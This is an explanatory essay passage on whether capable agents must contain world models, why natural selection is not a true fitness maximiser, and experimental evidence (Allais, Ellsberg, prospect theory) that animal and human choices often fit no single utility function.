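Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires δ to be below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options at the door always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though it knows nothing about the door.

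The guarantee is also weaker for agents that randomise. For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their largest error is 0.189 with 25 tries and 0.046 with 250. For agents that don't randomise, it is 0.105 and 0.033. Cifuentes also proved that, for these agents, questions about runs of successes and failures are enough if δ is below 1/2. The error then falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

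*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random choices and requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of questions. At k = 6, the robot can choose between chances of 0.65 and 0.35. If it turns the wrong way a fraction w of the time, it loses 0.30w of the best possible 0.65, which is a fraction of about 0.46w. A robot that loses at most a tenth of its best possible chance must therefore turn the right way at least 78% of the time. When the options are almost equal, wrong turns lower the robot's chance only slightly, so we can infer little from its choices.

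Cifuentes proved that in partly hidden environments, the model is still recoverable even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first turn, the robot can wander at random, because it will eventually come across the door and push it as often as the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. But its first turn must still be right, so its policy must reflect how often the door opens.

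The theorem depends on the goals concerning the true states and having no time limit. If they concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the agent's observations instead of the hidden states. They need to reset the environment to bring the agent back to the same situation and question it again. The resets needn't be exact, since bringing the agent to roughly the same beliefs adds only a small error.

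Nayebi asks what an agent has to remember. Suppose a mouse sees someone put cheese in one of two boxes and close the lids. The boxes now look the same wherever the cheese is. If the mouse reliably bets on the right box, its memory must differ between the two cases. In general, an agent that bets well must have different memories after any two histories that clearly call for different bets. It needn't distinguish two histories if no bet depends on the difference.

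### An earlier result about causes

The method of watching for a switch comes from an earlier theorem about causation. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. They proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, we can recover the causes of everything that affects the agent's utility if we know what the agent would do after each of a large set of these changes. The recovered causal model is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if it is nearly optimal.

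For example, in the first version of the umbrella case, the walker does better to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.5. Suppose it never rains from a clear sky, and we tell the walker that we will make the sky cloudy with probability q. If the walker starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.625, the chance of rain under a cloudy sky must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but a robot that moves things around does change its environment. The 2025 theorem covers such cases. Adapting to changed environments also requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If a lamp and the brightness of a room always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other, but it may make mistakes once someone covers the lamp.

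*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that the theorem assumes agents are told about each change, whereas real agents have to detect it through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without being told is harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model.

### Containing a model and using one

These theorems show that a policy contains enough information for us to construct a world model. They don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems still prove far more than Conant and Ashby did, since Conant and Ashby's "model" could be a rule that always takes the same action.

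Suppose the robot stores the number 7 for the door and follows the rule "turn right if k is below 7, otherwise turn left". It passes the test with ten pushes, and we can recover 0.7 from its choices, but it never predicts what will happen after either turn. A stored table of first moves would pass the test too. Like the commuter's table of buses, neither the rule nor the table of moves would change if the robot were told that the door now sticks.

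So the theorem doesn't fully justify the conclusion that there is "no capability without understanding", which appears in the lay summary accompanying the paper under its other title, *General agents need world models*. The theorem is about information, and understanding seems to require that the agent can use that information for more than the goals we tested. Someone else could use the recovered model to plan for entirely new goals, but the agent itself may not be able to.

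The recovered model also depends on how we ask the questions. The *Illustrated Summary* gives a hypothetical example in which we question a person about sodium intake and blood pressure, and then about diet and life expectancy. We could recover a causal model from each set of answers, but the person may not think in either set of terms. The post compares this to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which doesn't show that an agent has a utility function inside it.

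The probabilities in Savage's theorem also come from choices, but they may be unrelated to the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random, although one can produce such a policy without learning anything about the world. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it assumes the agent actually succeeds, which a random policy usually won't.

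Richens and colleagues also describe a version that recovers what the agent believes, whether or not those beliefs are true. They assume that the agent would do well if the environment were as it believes, rather than that it does well in the real environment. The same questions then reveal the agent's model with the same accuracy, so for the mistaken robot we would recover a belief close to 60%. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

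## Natural selection and the organisms it produces

Natural selection isn't an agent that can be given goals, so we can't query it as Richens and colleagues queried their agents. But we can follow the process step by step and see what its results depend on.

### Results that have already happened

Selection requires variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. Spiders meet all three conditions.

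1. They differ in the webs they spin, partly because they have different genes.
2. Those whose webs catch more flies leave more offspring on average.
3. Their young tend to spin webs like those of their parents.

Suppose 1 spider in 100 has a gene variant that makes its mesh slightly finer, and these spiders leave 10% more offspring than the others. If offspring copy a parent's genes, the ratio of fine-meshed spiders to others grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches about 139 to 1 after 100 generations, so more than 99% of spiders make the finer mesh. The change in each generation depends only on how many offspring spiders have already had.

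According to Arbital, it is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey. Strictly speaking, a spider spins a web because its ancestors' webs caught prey, not because of what the new web will catch. As long as flies behave as they always have, both explanations lead to the same predictions.

Natural selection and planning produce different behaviour when the environment changes, which is why Arbital calls selection pseudoconsequentialist. Its example is birth control. Our ancestors' desire for sex led to children, and contraception broke that link. A planner who wanted as many descendants as possible would have responded at once, but people's desires stayed much the same. Selection could still change those desires if people who inherit a stronger wish for children have more children, but only after those children are born. A learned habit also lags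 behind a change in the environment, but it can adjust within one lifetime.

### Fitness valleys

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height represents average fitness. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. A population on a low peak may be unable to reach a higher one because every route to it first goes down.

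For example, suppose spiders could catch more flies with thicker thread and wider spacing, but either change alone makes the web worse.

| Web | Relative number of offspring |
|---|---|
| Present design | 1.0 |
| Thicker thread only | 0.9 |
| Wider spacing only | 0.9 |
| Both changes | 1.2 |

An engineer comparing finished designs would choose the web with both changes, but under selection, spiders with only one change become rarer in each generation. After 20 generations, the ratio of these spiders to those with the present design falls to about an eighth of what it was.

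A population can still reach the finished design if both mutations occur in the same spider, if a harmful one spreads by chance in a small population, or if the environment changes so that the intermediate web is no longer worse. But the advantage of the finished design doesn't make any of these events more likely.

### Whether fitness goes up

Selection can't look ahead, but it might still maximise something, as water settles at the lowest point nearby. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Birch separates four claims people make about this. A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour.

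| What is maximised | Where evolution stops | Which way it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Each organism's own fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the fittest phenotype available | Selection reliably moves the population towards that point |

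The claims about average fitness hold in some simple models, in which a single gene affects survival, mating is random, and fitness doesn't depend on how common each variant is. They can fail without these assumptions. In 1964 Moran constructed a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped a parent may harm a child whose other genes are different.

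The best-known argument that selection raises fitness is what Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. In a version for separate generations, it is

increase in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness

Additive genetic variance measures how much organisms differ in fitness because of the separate effects of their genes, excluding the effects of particular combinations of genes. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, and offspring are copies of their parents. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem gives an increase of 1/2. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average rises to 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.

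Average fitness can fall even though variance is never negative, because the number of offspring each type leaves can change. The calculation assumed that the two types would go on leaving one and three. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than the others, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads. With the same starting numbers, such a population might develop like this.

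| Generation | Share selfish | Offspring of each selfless individual | Offspring of each selfish individual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 75% | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 100% | none left | 1 | 1 |

Between the first two generations, the change in the mix of types would have raised the average by 0.5, as the theorem predicts. But every organism now has one fewer offspring, so the average falls by 0.5 overall. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when an organism's fitness depends on how common the different types are.

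George Price worked out in 1972 that the theorem is correct if it concerns only part of the change. Fisher attributed the rest to a deteriorating environment, which here includes having more selfish neighbours. Birch objects that selection caused that deterioration too, by making selfishness more common, so we can't treat the part the theorem describes as the whole effect of selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested interpreting that part as the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that selection can't act in a constant environment in cases like this one, because selection itself changes the environment.

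Gardner thinks the partial result is the useful one. Someone who expected individuals to behave as if they were trying to increase their own fitness would correctly predict that the population becomes more selfish, while someone who expected average fitness to rise would predict the opposite. This is a good defence of using individual fitness to predict which traits will spread. Even so, nothing in the example reaches a maximum for the population, and everyone ends up with fewer offspring than the selfless half would have had if nobody had been selfish.

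Frequency dependence is common. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested five beneficial mutations, alone and in pairs, from a long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria live in a simple sugar solution meant to minimise interactions between strains. Yet in about 80% of the pairs of strains tested, one strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and usually shrank as the strain spread. One cause is that a fast-growing strain uses up the sugar sooner when it is the majority, which leaves less time for its advantage to build up. In at least two pairs, the advantage became a disadvantage once the strain was common enough, so neither strain would eliminate the other.

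### Grafen's links

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify treating each organism as a maximising agent by relating a mathematical description of changing gene frequencies to one of an agent choosing the best available strategy. Birch explains the two ideas that connect these descriptions, scope for selection and potential for positive selection. There is scope for selection if some possible inherited trait would be expected to become more or less common, and any difference in fitness between individuals is enough to meet this condition. There is potential for positive selection when some feasible phenotype would spread if it were present.

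Grafen proved four links:

1. If every individual behaves optimally, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
2. If all fall equally short of the optimum, there is potential but no scope.
3. If some do better than others, there is scope, and each gene becomes more or less common according to how closely it goes with success.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual behaves optimally.

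The proofs assume that there are no mutations, that every organism faces the same problem, and that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. The original version also excluded social interactions. Grafen later proved the links for interactions between relatives, using inclusive fitness in place of an organism's own number of offspring. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's offspring, leaving out the effects of others' behaviour, and adds the effects of its own behaviour on relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely related they are. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can have three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + 1/2 × 3 = +0.5. Selection can favour this sacrifice because the sister probably shares the genes that cause it.

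Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that evolution leads to optimal organisms. A population may stop evolving while there is still scope for selection. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with none 0.9, and those with two 0.2. If mating is random, the gene's frequency settles at one ninth.

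| Copies of the gene | Fitness | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 79% |
| One | 1 | 20% |
| Two | 0.2 | 1% |

The equilibrium is stable, but four fifths of the people don't have the best phenotype. If everyone instead started with exactly one copy, every individual would be optimal and there would be neither scope nor potential for selection. But a quarter of their children would have no copies and another quarter would have two, so average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.775 in one generation. Grafen has discussed such cases and admits that they may cast doubt on the value of the links.

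One reply is that the sickle-cell equilibrium is only temporary. Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. A mutation might eventually protect against malaria without causing anaemia. But that mutation would have to arise while malaria is still a threat, and Grafen's proofs exclude mutation.

The links also hold in populations that never reach a stable state. If three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each spreads in turn because it does better than its current rivals, and no improvement accumulates. Birch therefore doubts that theory alone will show that selection always maximises something. He suggests looking for the conditions under which it does, then testing whether they held when a particular trait evolved.

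### Good years and bad years

Even if organisms don't affect one another, the type with the highest expected number of offspring may end up outnumbered. Suppose type A always leaves 2 offspring, while type B leaves 4 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally common. B has the higher expected number, (4 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.25. But after one year of each kind, A's population has grown fourfold and B's only twofold.

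This happens because growth compounds. Over 20 years, B overtakes A only if at least 14 of those years are good, which has a probability of about 6%. B's average population is larger only because B grows enormous in those rare cases.

We can restore the maximising description by taking utility to be the logarithm of the number of offspring, since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers. With logarithms to base 2,

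EU(A) = log 2 = 1

EU(B) = 1/2 × log 4 + 1/2 × log 0.5 = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5

and A comes out ahead, as it should. The same calculation tells gamblers how much to stake if they want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

The logarithm is the right utility function only because all Bs have their good and bad years at the same time. If each B's good and bad years were independent of the others', half of a large population would leave 4 offspring every year and half would leave 0.5. Type B would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and outgrow A, so the utility function would be the number of offspring.

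McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, calculate how much more a shared risk slows a gene's spread than independent risks with the same average death rate. A catastrophe that comes every 20 years on average and kills 60% of a gene's carriers causes an average death rate of 3% a year, but slows the gene's spread as much as independent deaths at about 4.6% a year would. They suggest that this may help explain why people dread disasters that kill many at once, although the argument applies only if the victims include a large share of the gene's carriers.

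The logarithm of an organism's own offspring still isn't quite the right utility function. For example, each member of a type C might behave like A with probability 5/6 and like B with probability 1/6.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Growth after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 2.33 | 1.75 | 4.08 |

C outgrows both. But an individual that maximised the expected logarithm of its own offspring would always behave like A, and an expected-utility maximiser never does better by choosing at random than by taking its best option. To describe C as a maximiser, we have to apply the logarithm to the growth of the whole type. That description then fits the policy the members share, but not their individual choices.

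Such random choice can look strange in an individual. Suppose nests in a valley fail in wet years, nests on a hill fail in dry years, and 70% of years are wet. A single bird always has a better chance on the hill, but a type that always nested there would die out in the first dry year. The type that grows fastest nests on the hill 70% of the time. *To maximize or randomize?* describes a model of this kind by Brennan and Lo, who use it to explain probability matching, the tendency to guess each outcome as often as it occurs instead of always guessing the most likely one.

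Organisms may also play safe for reasons unrelated to shared luck. In winter a small bird needs enough fat to survive the night, but extra weight makes it slower to escape from predators. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies* explains that such birds store more fat when temperatures are more variable. Slightly too little fat can kill a bird, while slightly too much is only a handicap, so this caution increases the bird's ordinary average fitness.

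We have to work out which quantity selection maximises, if any, from how a population lives and grows. *Modelling optimal behavioural strategies in structured populations* defines evolutionary fitness as any function that ranks each strategy above those it outcompetes. Any increasing function of it works equally well, and the ranking may depend on how the population started. Fitness in this sense closely resembles a utility function that summarises choices. It is informative if we can calculate it from births and deaths before we know which strategy wins, but not if we assign the highest number to whichever strategy survived.

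### Organisms carry out adaptations

Huneman (2020), in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post-Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology*, points out that biologists sometimes talk as if selection chose the best traits and sometimes as if organisms chose the best strategies. Even if selection did maximise fitness, it wouldn't follow that organisms try to. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that we should think of individual organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

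Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) illustrates this with taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them tended to leave more descendants. Today many people can buy as much of both as they like, and eating too much harms them, but ice cream still tastes good. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds adjusted to whatever would now increase fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

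Taste buds still work as before although their effects have changed, like the thermostat whose heater had begun to cool the room. The thermostat had a designer who pictured the result, while taste buds came only from a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children.

A chess program that searches ahead scores the positions it could reach, and would play differently if we changed the scores. Nothing in a taste bud represents the number of descendants, so there is no such score to change. This answers the objection that carrying out adaptations could be how organisms maximise fitness, just as executing instructions is how a chess computer plays to win. The objection still works on the predictive reading, because fitness can be a good guide to what an animal will do in the conditions its ancestors lived in.

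Some organisms also plan. Arbital notes that selection for reproduction eventually produced humans, who forecast consequences explicitly. Someone who wants chocolate can work out which shop is open and how to get there, but the goal of this plan is chocolate, not reproduction. On the process reading, a person may therefore maximise expected utility while planning, with a utility function that does not depend on their number of descendants.

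### Oranges, bananas and apples

Selection for effective behaviour need not produce animals that choose consistently. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal that gains food as fast as possible can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result requires only that the options present now help predict which are likely to appear soon, and that some options take longer to handle than others.

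For example, suppose an animal can take one of two fruits. It can't look for other food while eating, so it should subtract the value of the lost time from the energy in the fruit. An orange and an apple appear together only when food is plentiful and a minute of searching is worth 1.2 units of energy. Other pairs appear when food is scarcer and a minute is worth 0.8.

| Fruit | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net value when food is scarce | Net value when food is plentiful |
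|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 6 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Banana | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Apple | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The animal should take an orange over a banana and a banana over an apple, but an apple over an orange. A third option can change its choice in the same way, even if the animal doesn't take it, if its presence is a sign of better times. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found another reason for such cycles. An option that an animal passes up now may still be available later, as insurance against a run of bad luck.

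*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* points out that the animals in the 2014 result do have a consistent utility function, but over long-run energy gain instead of pieces of fruit. Unlike a utility function that gives a point for every action an animal actually takes, this explanation can be tested. It predicts that the cycle will disappear if the fruits stop carrying information about future food and the animal has time to learn this.

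### How closely organisms approximate maximisers

Gardner defends the view that organisms appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness, but he does not claim that they succeed perfectly. Something can appear designed for a purpose it fails to achieve, as a broken watch does. Biologists who use this approach work out what the best possible organism would do in given circumstances and compare that with what a real one does. When the two differ, the biologists have usually overlooked something about the animal's life, so they revise the model and test it again.

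Gardner describes this as a research method rather than a hypothesis, and it has been very productive. But its success doesn't show how close organisms are to the optimum, because when a model doesn't match the organism, researchers revise the model and keep the assumption of optimality. The method is most convincing when the revised model also explains something it wasn't built to explain.

In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options with different chances of food after a delay. The starlings preferred the option with the lower chance if it told them straight away whether food was coming, although they couldn't use the information. They got less food as a result. In the wild, early news of failure is useful because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can give up the chase. This would explain the preference,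 and it fits the finding that the birds showed no such preference when the news came just before the outcome, too late to save any time.

Other inconsistencies seem to come from the way an animal's body works. The worm *C. elegans* appears to be a good utility maximiser in one experiment and a poor one in another. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms' choices fitted a utility function when both the kinds and amounts of food varied. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the first of three odours to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out the explanation that applied to the company board, in which each individual is consistent and only the majority's choices form a cycle. They traced the cycle to single sensory neurons, in which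 one odour can alter the response to another without an equal effect in the other direction.

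## Human choices that fit no single utility function

People, unlike worms and starlings, can explain their choices, and they can reconsider when someone points out that two of those choices conflict. Economists and psychologists have designed questions to bring out such conflicts, and many people stand by their answers.

### Allais's tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous example in 1953. In a version with dollars, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between gambles A and B, and then separately between C and D.

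| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Option A gives $1 million for certain, while B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and D gives a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune, and D over C because a 10% chance is hardly worse than 11% and the prize is much bigger.

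No utility function allows both preferences. Let u0, u1 and u5 be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = u1 − (0.10 u5 + 0.89 u1 + 0.01 u0) = 0.11 u1 − 0.10 u5 − 0.01 u0

EU(C) − EU(D) = (0.11 u1 + 0.89 u0) − (0.10 u5 + 0.90 u0) = 0.11 u1 − 0.10 u5 − 0.01 u0

The two differences are equal, so an expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. A cautious maximiser can choose A and C, and a bold one can choose B and D, but choosing A and D or B and C is ruled out. As the table shows, the two questions differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each question those tickets pay the same whichever gamble you take. The independence axiom therefore requires you to ignore them.

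Allais also described a related pattern, the common-ratio effect. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested it in 1979, 80% of people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second question divides both chances in the first by four. With the utility of winning nothing set to 0, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so an expected-utility maximiser's preference can't change.

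### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem similar to Allais's, except that some of the probabilities are unknown. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $100 if your bet succeeds and lose $100 if it fails.

Suppose that 30 of 90 balls are red and the other 60 are white or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on white, since they know how many balls are red and there might be no white ones. But they would also rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow", since they know that exactly 60 balls are white or yellow.

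With only two possible outcomes, an expected-utility maximiser who likes winning just takes the bet that is more likely to win. Preferring red to white therefore requires

P(red) > P(white)

and preferring "white or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires

P(white) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(white) > P(red)

No single set of probabilities meets both conditions. Someone who suspected the experimenter of filling the urn to make them lose could justify both bets, but only by assigning different probabilities for the two questions. Savage's method of inferring a single set of beliefs from bets therefore fails for these people. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself made such choices and wanted to keep them.

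### Cycles, prices and wording

Someone who chooses A and D may still be able to rank every gamble. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* points out that a person who gives up only that axiom can still rank their options and choose consistently, but they don't rank them by expected utility. Other experiments suggest that some people's choices don't form a ranking at all.

In 1969 Tversky had students choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, with prizes of $5.00, $4.75, $4.50, $4.25 and $4.00. The chances of winning were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 in 24, so the gambles with smaller prizes had higher average payoffs. Cards showed each prize as a number but the chance only as the shaded part of a circle, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. Some students usually took the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with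 the last. They therefore preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on to the fifth, but the fifth to the first. Tversky had picked his eight students from 18 because they had already shown signs of such a cycle, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that most data of this kind fit people who waver between several rankings, each of them consistent.

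Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different conflict in 1971. People often chose the safer of two bets but asked a higher price for the riskier one. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Of 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one, while 144 never priced the safer bet higher when they had chosen the riskier one.

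Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but says the safer bet is worth $3 to them and the long shot $5. If these prices measure preference, the person prefers the long shot, which contradicts their choice, so no single utility function fits both. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that students in an earlier experiment had shown this pattern because they didn't take made-up bets seriously. When Grether and Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, people who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real money at stake, and 70% of the time with it.

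These reversals come mostly from people overpricing the long shot, probably because naming a sum of money draws attention to the prizes. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) added choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money, and found that this overpricing alone accounted for about two thirds of reversals. Only about a tenth involved a cycle in people's choices.

Wording can also reverse a preference. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would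 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes expected utility in two ways. It values gains and losses from a reference point instead of final outcomes, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. With the typical figures they estimated in 1992, the value of a gain or loss x is

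v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains this gives the following weights.

| Probability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 |
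| 0.10 | 0.186 |
| 0.20 | 0.261 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 |
| 0.80 | 0.607 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 1 |

People who follow this rule overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A drop in probability from 100% to 99% matters far more to them than a drop from 11% to 10%.

The theory predicts the common-ratio effect with these figures. If we count the value of $4,000 as 1, the value of $3,000 is 0.78. The certain $3,000 is then valued at 0.78 and the 80% chance of $4,000 at 0.61, so the theory predicts that people choose the $3,000. If we divide both chances by four, the 25% chance of $3,000 is valued at 0.23 and the 20% chance of $4,000 at 0.26, so it predicts that they choose the $4,000 gamble.

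To apply the theory to Allais's gamble B, we weight the best prize by w(0.10) and the middle one by w(0.99) − w(0.10). We set the value of nothing to 0 and of $1 million to 1. Under expected utility, choosing A requires $5 million to be worth less than 1.1, and choosing D requires it to be worth more than 1.1, so no value fits both choices. Prospect theory produces both if $5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47. However, the exponent 0.88 makes it worth 4.1, so with the 1992 figures the theory predicts that people will choose B. Those figures come from gambles for at most a few hundred dollars. For the theory to predict A, the value of money would have to level off much faster for millions.

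In the disease problem, the wording changes the reference point. If "200 saved" is a gain, saving 200 people for certain has 0.38 of the value of saving all 600, and the gamble has 0.34. If "400 die" is a loss, the certain loss counts as 0.70 of losing all 600 and the gamble as 0.56, so we would expect people to gamble.

With a fixed reference point, prospect theory gives each gamble a single value, so it can't explain Tversky's cycles or why someone would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. It can explain choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, because the 1992 version allows event weights that don't come from any probabilities. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions and found most of the same patterns, though they were often weaker.

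### Measuring inconsistency

These questions are designed to expose inconsistent choices, so they don't show how inconsistent people usually are. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014) tested 1,182 Dutch adults on 25 ordinary-looking budget problems. In each problem, participants divided their spending between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal odds for each. The accounts' prices varied from problem to problem.

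Suppose someone has 100 to spend each time. When a token costs 1 in the first account and 2 in the second, they buy 20 in the first and 40 in the second. When the prices swap, they buy 40 in the first and 20 in the second. Each time they could have bought the other combination for 80, so each choice implies that they prefer the combination they bought, and the two preferences contradict each other. The researchers' score is the largest share of each budget that can be counted before such a contradiction appears. Here it is 0.8, because with less than 80 the person could not have afforded the other combination. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

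The average score was 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. People who scored one standard deviation higher tended to have 15% to 19% more household wealth, though this doesn't show that consistency made them richer.

A score of 1 shows only that some utility function over the amounts in the two accounts fits the choices, which is a weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Someone who always put everything into the first account would score 1, even when its tokens cost twice as much and the second account was just as likely to pay. A machine that always bought equal numbers of tokens in both accounts would also score 1, even if it had no information about what the tokens were for.

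### How robust the Allais pattern is

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found the effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no clear effect in 43, and the reverse in 15. They report that the Allais pattern is even less reliable, appearing in 38 of 81 designs and reversing in 16. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, an earlier version of their work on that pattern, lists the results of each experiment.

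| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, Allais's original questions | 8.8 million, imaginary | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, split into three steps | 8.8 million, imaginary | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 5.7 million, imaginary | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues | 23, real | 3.2% | 56.2% |

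Blavatskyy and colleagues find that the pattern is more common when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see plain probabilities instead of a series of stages. It tends to reverse when gamble B's chances of the top prize and of nothing are about equal, as in the last row of the table, where they were 20% and 25%. But people who choose B and C also violate expected utility, so the reversals are evidence against Allais's explanation, not for expected utility.

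Random error is a more serious challenge, because it can produce the common-ratio pattern even when someone's underlying preferences satisfy every axiom. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.85 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000. A certain $3,000 is better than an 80% chance of $4,000 by 0.05, but dividing both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, reduces the gap to 0.0125. If each comparison also has a separate random error, equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, this person will choose the certain $3,000 75% of the time but the 25% chance of $3,000 only 56% of the time. They will show the common-ratio pattern, choosing the certain $3,000 in the first comparison and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second, in 33% of pairs, and the reverse pattern in only 14%.

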